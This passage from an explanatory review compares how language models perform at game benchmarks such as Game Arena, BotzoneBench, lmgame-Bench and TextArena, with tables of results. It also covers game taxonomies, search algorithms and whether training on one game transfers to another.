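| Checkers | No | 4 | 0 | 0 | Opus 5, 2.9 times as much |
| Four in a Row | No | 8 | 0 | 2 | Opus 5, 2.1 times |
| Dots and Boxes | No | 28 | 0 | 8 | Opus 5, 2.8 times |
| Lines of Action | No | 14 | 1 | 3 | Opus 5, 1.7 times |
| Chess | No | 0 | 0 | 8 | Opus 5, 1.1 times |
| Dark Hex | Yes | 25 | 0 | 15 | Opus 5, 3.0 times |
| Coin Game | Yes | 7 | 26 | 7 | Opus 5, 3.0 times |
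| Poker | Yes | 82 | 0 | 118 | Sol, 2.2 times |
| Bargaining | Yes | 2 | 12 | 8 | Sol, 2.1 times |

The categories partly predict which system does well. Opus 5 won four of the five perfect-information games, and Sol won at poker and bargaining. Chess is a clear exception, because Sol won every match. Dark Hex, an imperfect-information game, may be another. Opus 5 was ahead, but two equal players would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

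The amount of reasoning predicts the results slightly better. The model that wrote more won in seven of the nine games. The Coin Game was a tie, and in chess the two models wrote almost the same amount. This does not prove that longer reasoning caused the wins, since a model may write more in games it understands better. But Opus 5 may be weak at bargaining partly because it wrote so little there, rather than because it has a general difficulty with hidden information.

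The models also have different poker styles. Opus 5 bet or raised in 49.6% of its actions and Sol in 29.4%.

Plomecka and colleagues summarise such differences as skill profiles. They multiply a model's results in each game by the human raters' scores for that game's demands, then average across the games. By this measure, Opus 5 is stronger at planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Sol is stronger at handling uncertainty, social reasoning and language. The profiles are a weighted version of the match results, so they cannot show that these skills caused the results. The language comparison is especially weak because Opus 5 has no rating in Word Association, the only game that depends heavily on language.

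### BotzoneBench and the problem of chance

Game Arena's ratings depend on which other models take part. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing language models against fixed opponents from Botzone, a website for game-playing programs. It sorts these programs into levels: level 0 moves at random, and each higher level typically wins 70% to 90% of its games against the one below. A model moves up when it wins at least half of its decided games at its current level.

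The table shows the level at which each of the five largest models stopped. Levels are not comparable between games because some games have more programs, or stronger ones.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Gomoku | Ataxx | Reversi | Chess | Texas hold'em | Fight the Landlord | Mahjong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
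| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first five games have perfect information and the last three have imperfect information. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best model in every game except chess, so the type of information did not affect which model came first in the other seven.

These results are almost the reverse of Game Arena's, where the same model came first in chess and eighth of ten in poker. Several differences between the tests could matter. BotzoneBench gives models a list of legal moves, while Game Arena does not. BotzoneBench's poker matches last 20 hands and are played against programs, and few strong ones were available. In Game Arena, the opponents were other language models, which could study each other for 100 hands. Two tests that use the same game therefore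 may not measure the same ability.

BotzoneBench has a more basic problem as a test of the categories, which is that it can't separate the effect of hidden information from that of chance. None of its five perfect-information games involves chance, while all three of its hidden-information games use shuffled cards or tiles. If a model did worse on the second group, the reason could be hidden information, chance or the number of players, since Fight the Landlord has three players and mahjong has four. To separate hidden information from chance, a test needs games from all four cells of this table.

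| | No chance | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | Chess, Reversi | Backgammon |
| Something hidden | Dark Hex, Stratego | Poker, mahjong |

Game Arena does a little better because it includes Dark Hex, but it has no game like backgammon.

### Changing only what players can see

A cleaner test would be to give the same models two versions of one game that differ only in what the players can see. Hex and Dark Hex are one such pair. Chess and Fog of War chess, which Obscuro plays, are nearly another.

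Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of their Hex games. If A also wins 70% of their Dark Hex games, hiding the stones has not changed which model is better. If A wins only 40%, either A is weak at playing with hidden stones or B is strong at it. With many models, a tester could check whether the ranking changes more between Hex and Dark Hex than between two separate runs of Hex.

Even these pairs differ in more than visibility. Fog of War chess has different rules about check and how to win. Language models have also been trained on far more text about chess than about Fog of War chess, so they might do worse simply because the game is unfamiliar. A third version, with the unfamiliar rules but a fully visible board, would separate these effects.

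Game Arena doesn't allow this comparison because it includes Dark Hex but not Hex, and chess but not Fog of War chess. Battleday and colleagues made a similar comparison for missing rules by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro on DiG-bench with and without a description of each game. Their result is much stronger evidence about the effect of missing rules than any comparison between different games could be.

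### Letting the results group the games

Researchers can also look for groups in the results rather than start with categories. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' rankings in video games with their rankings on 20 other tests. Results in Sokoban tended to match those in mathematics and coding, and results in the courtroom game Ace Attorney matched those in language tests. Tetris and 2048 were closest to tests of pattern recognition. The games seem to group by what the player works with, such as text or a grid, at least as much as by what information is hidden.

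They also tried to predict each game's ranking from five abilities: language, physics, visual understanding, mathematics and coding. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.93 for Sokoban and 0.85 for Ace Attorney, but only 0.25 for 2048. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because the analysis used only eight models. With eight models and five predictors, an ordinary linear fit to random numbers would explain 5/7 of the variation on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. None of the published weights is negative, and a fit that ruled out negative weights would have a lower chance correlation, but eight models are still too few to establish which abilities a game needs.

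A larger analysis, *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, uses results from *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 50 text-based games. It fits a statistical model to about 38,000 matches in which 57 language models and some humans played 30 two-player games. The statistical model describes both players and games using the same small set of skills, which it infers from the results. For example, if language model A scores 2 on one skill and 0 on another, while language model B scores 1 on both, A would have the advantage in a game that needs only the first skill, and B in a game that needs only the second.

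The analysis also separates matches that end early, because of a timeout or repeated illegal moves, from matches won by good play. Without this separation, a model that often makes illegal moves in chess might seem weak at perfect-information games when its real problem is following the format.

In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) compare games by who beats whom. For each game, they draw a network called a response graph, in which each point is a strategy or a trained program and each arrow shows which of two does better against the other. The network is a loop for rock, paper, scissors and a ladder for a game in which stronger players always beat weaker ones. They measure the shape of each network and place games with similar shapes near each other on a map.

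A map of who beats whom may not match the usual categories. Go has perfect information, but it has a loop in which an attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacking program. Werewolf hides information, yet the full Game Arena results contained no loops. The shape also depends on who is playing, since KataGo and the amateurs would form a ladder without the attacking program.

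### Do algorithms still divide by information?

For most of the history of game-playing programs, the method depended on the type of information: programs used tree search for chess and Go, and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) for poker. *Student of Games*, which Martin Schmid and colleagues published in its final form in 2023, used one algorithm for both types of game. The algorithm alternated between adding promising moves to a game tree and running CFR on the tree, with a neural network to evaluate the players' beliefs. In a perfect-information game, those beliefs contain only one position. The program played chess and Go well, but was weaker at them than AlphaZero.

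In 2026 Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, write a tree search algorithm that had to work in 50 games. The model repeatedly edited the code, and an automatic system kept the versions that played best. Separate code supplied knowledge about each game, such as which moves look promising. The researchers compared the resulting algorithms with 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search, including PUCT, the version AlphaZero uses. Each program had 50 milliseconds per move.

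| Games | Number of games | Share in which the new algorithms ranked above PUCT |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 50 | 65.2% |
| New games designed by people | 19 | 62.2% |
| New games generated by software | 360 | 70.4% |
| Games with neural networks for evaluation | 17 | 52.9% |

The advantage carried over to unfamiliar games, but with neural networks it was too small to distinguish from a tie. One search algorithm can therefore be useful in both perfect-information and imperfect-information games.

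The program still treats perfect- and imperfect-information games differently, because it has to fill in any hidden information before it can simulate moves. The version that Li and colleagues studied most closely also explores 25% more in imperfect-information games. They do not show that this adjustment is essential, since removing any one of the program's main features had mixed effects in games without neural networks.

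Equilibrium methods are also still harder to exploit. In Leduc poker, the best version of the new system had an exploitability of 0.91, while CFR gets close to zero in games this small. Adding the code Gemini had written to guess the opponent's hidden cards raised exploitability to 1.21. That code infers the cards from the opponent's actions, so an opponent can mislead it by playing as if they held different ones.

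The general algorithms did not replace specialised programs either. They scored 32% to 41% in Othello and at most 7% in chess against dedicated engines at their weakest settings. At medium and high settings, the engines won nearly every game.

### Does training on one game help with another?

If two games need the same skill, practice at one should improve play at the other. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on simplified versions of either Sokoban or Tetris. They then tested it on both games and on other tasks. The table gives its scores as percentages.

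| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same size as in training | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two types of block | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Stacking blocks, shown as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
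| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban nearly doubled a model's score in the easier version of Tetris, but training on Tetris helped much less with Sokoban. A label shared by both games cannot explain this difference, because it applies equally in both directions. The training also improved the model's results in a simulated online shop, which resembles neither game, but the model did not improve at mathematics and got worse at database queries.

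Some of the gain may come from learning how to answer rather than how to plan. In slides about the project, Hu and colleagues report that asking the untrained model to write its reasoning in a marked section changed its scores a lot. On some tasks, including the block-stacking puzzle, the trained models still did better than the untrained one whichever format it used, so the format does not explain the whole gain.

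Training on a mixture of Sokoban and school mathematics improved the model at both, but by less than training on either one alone.
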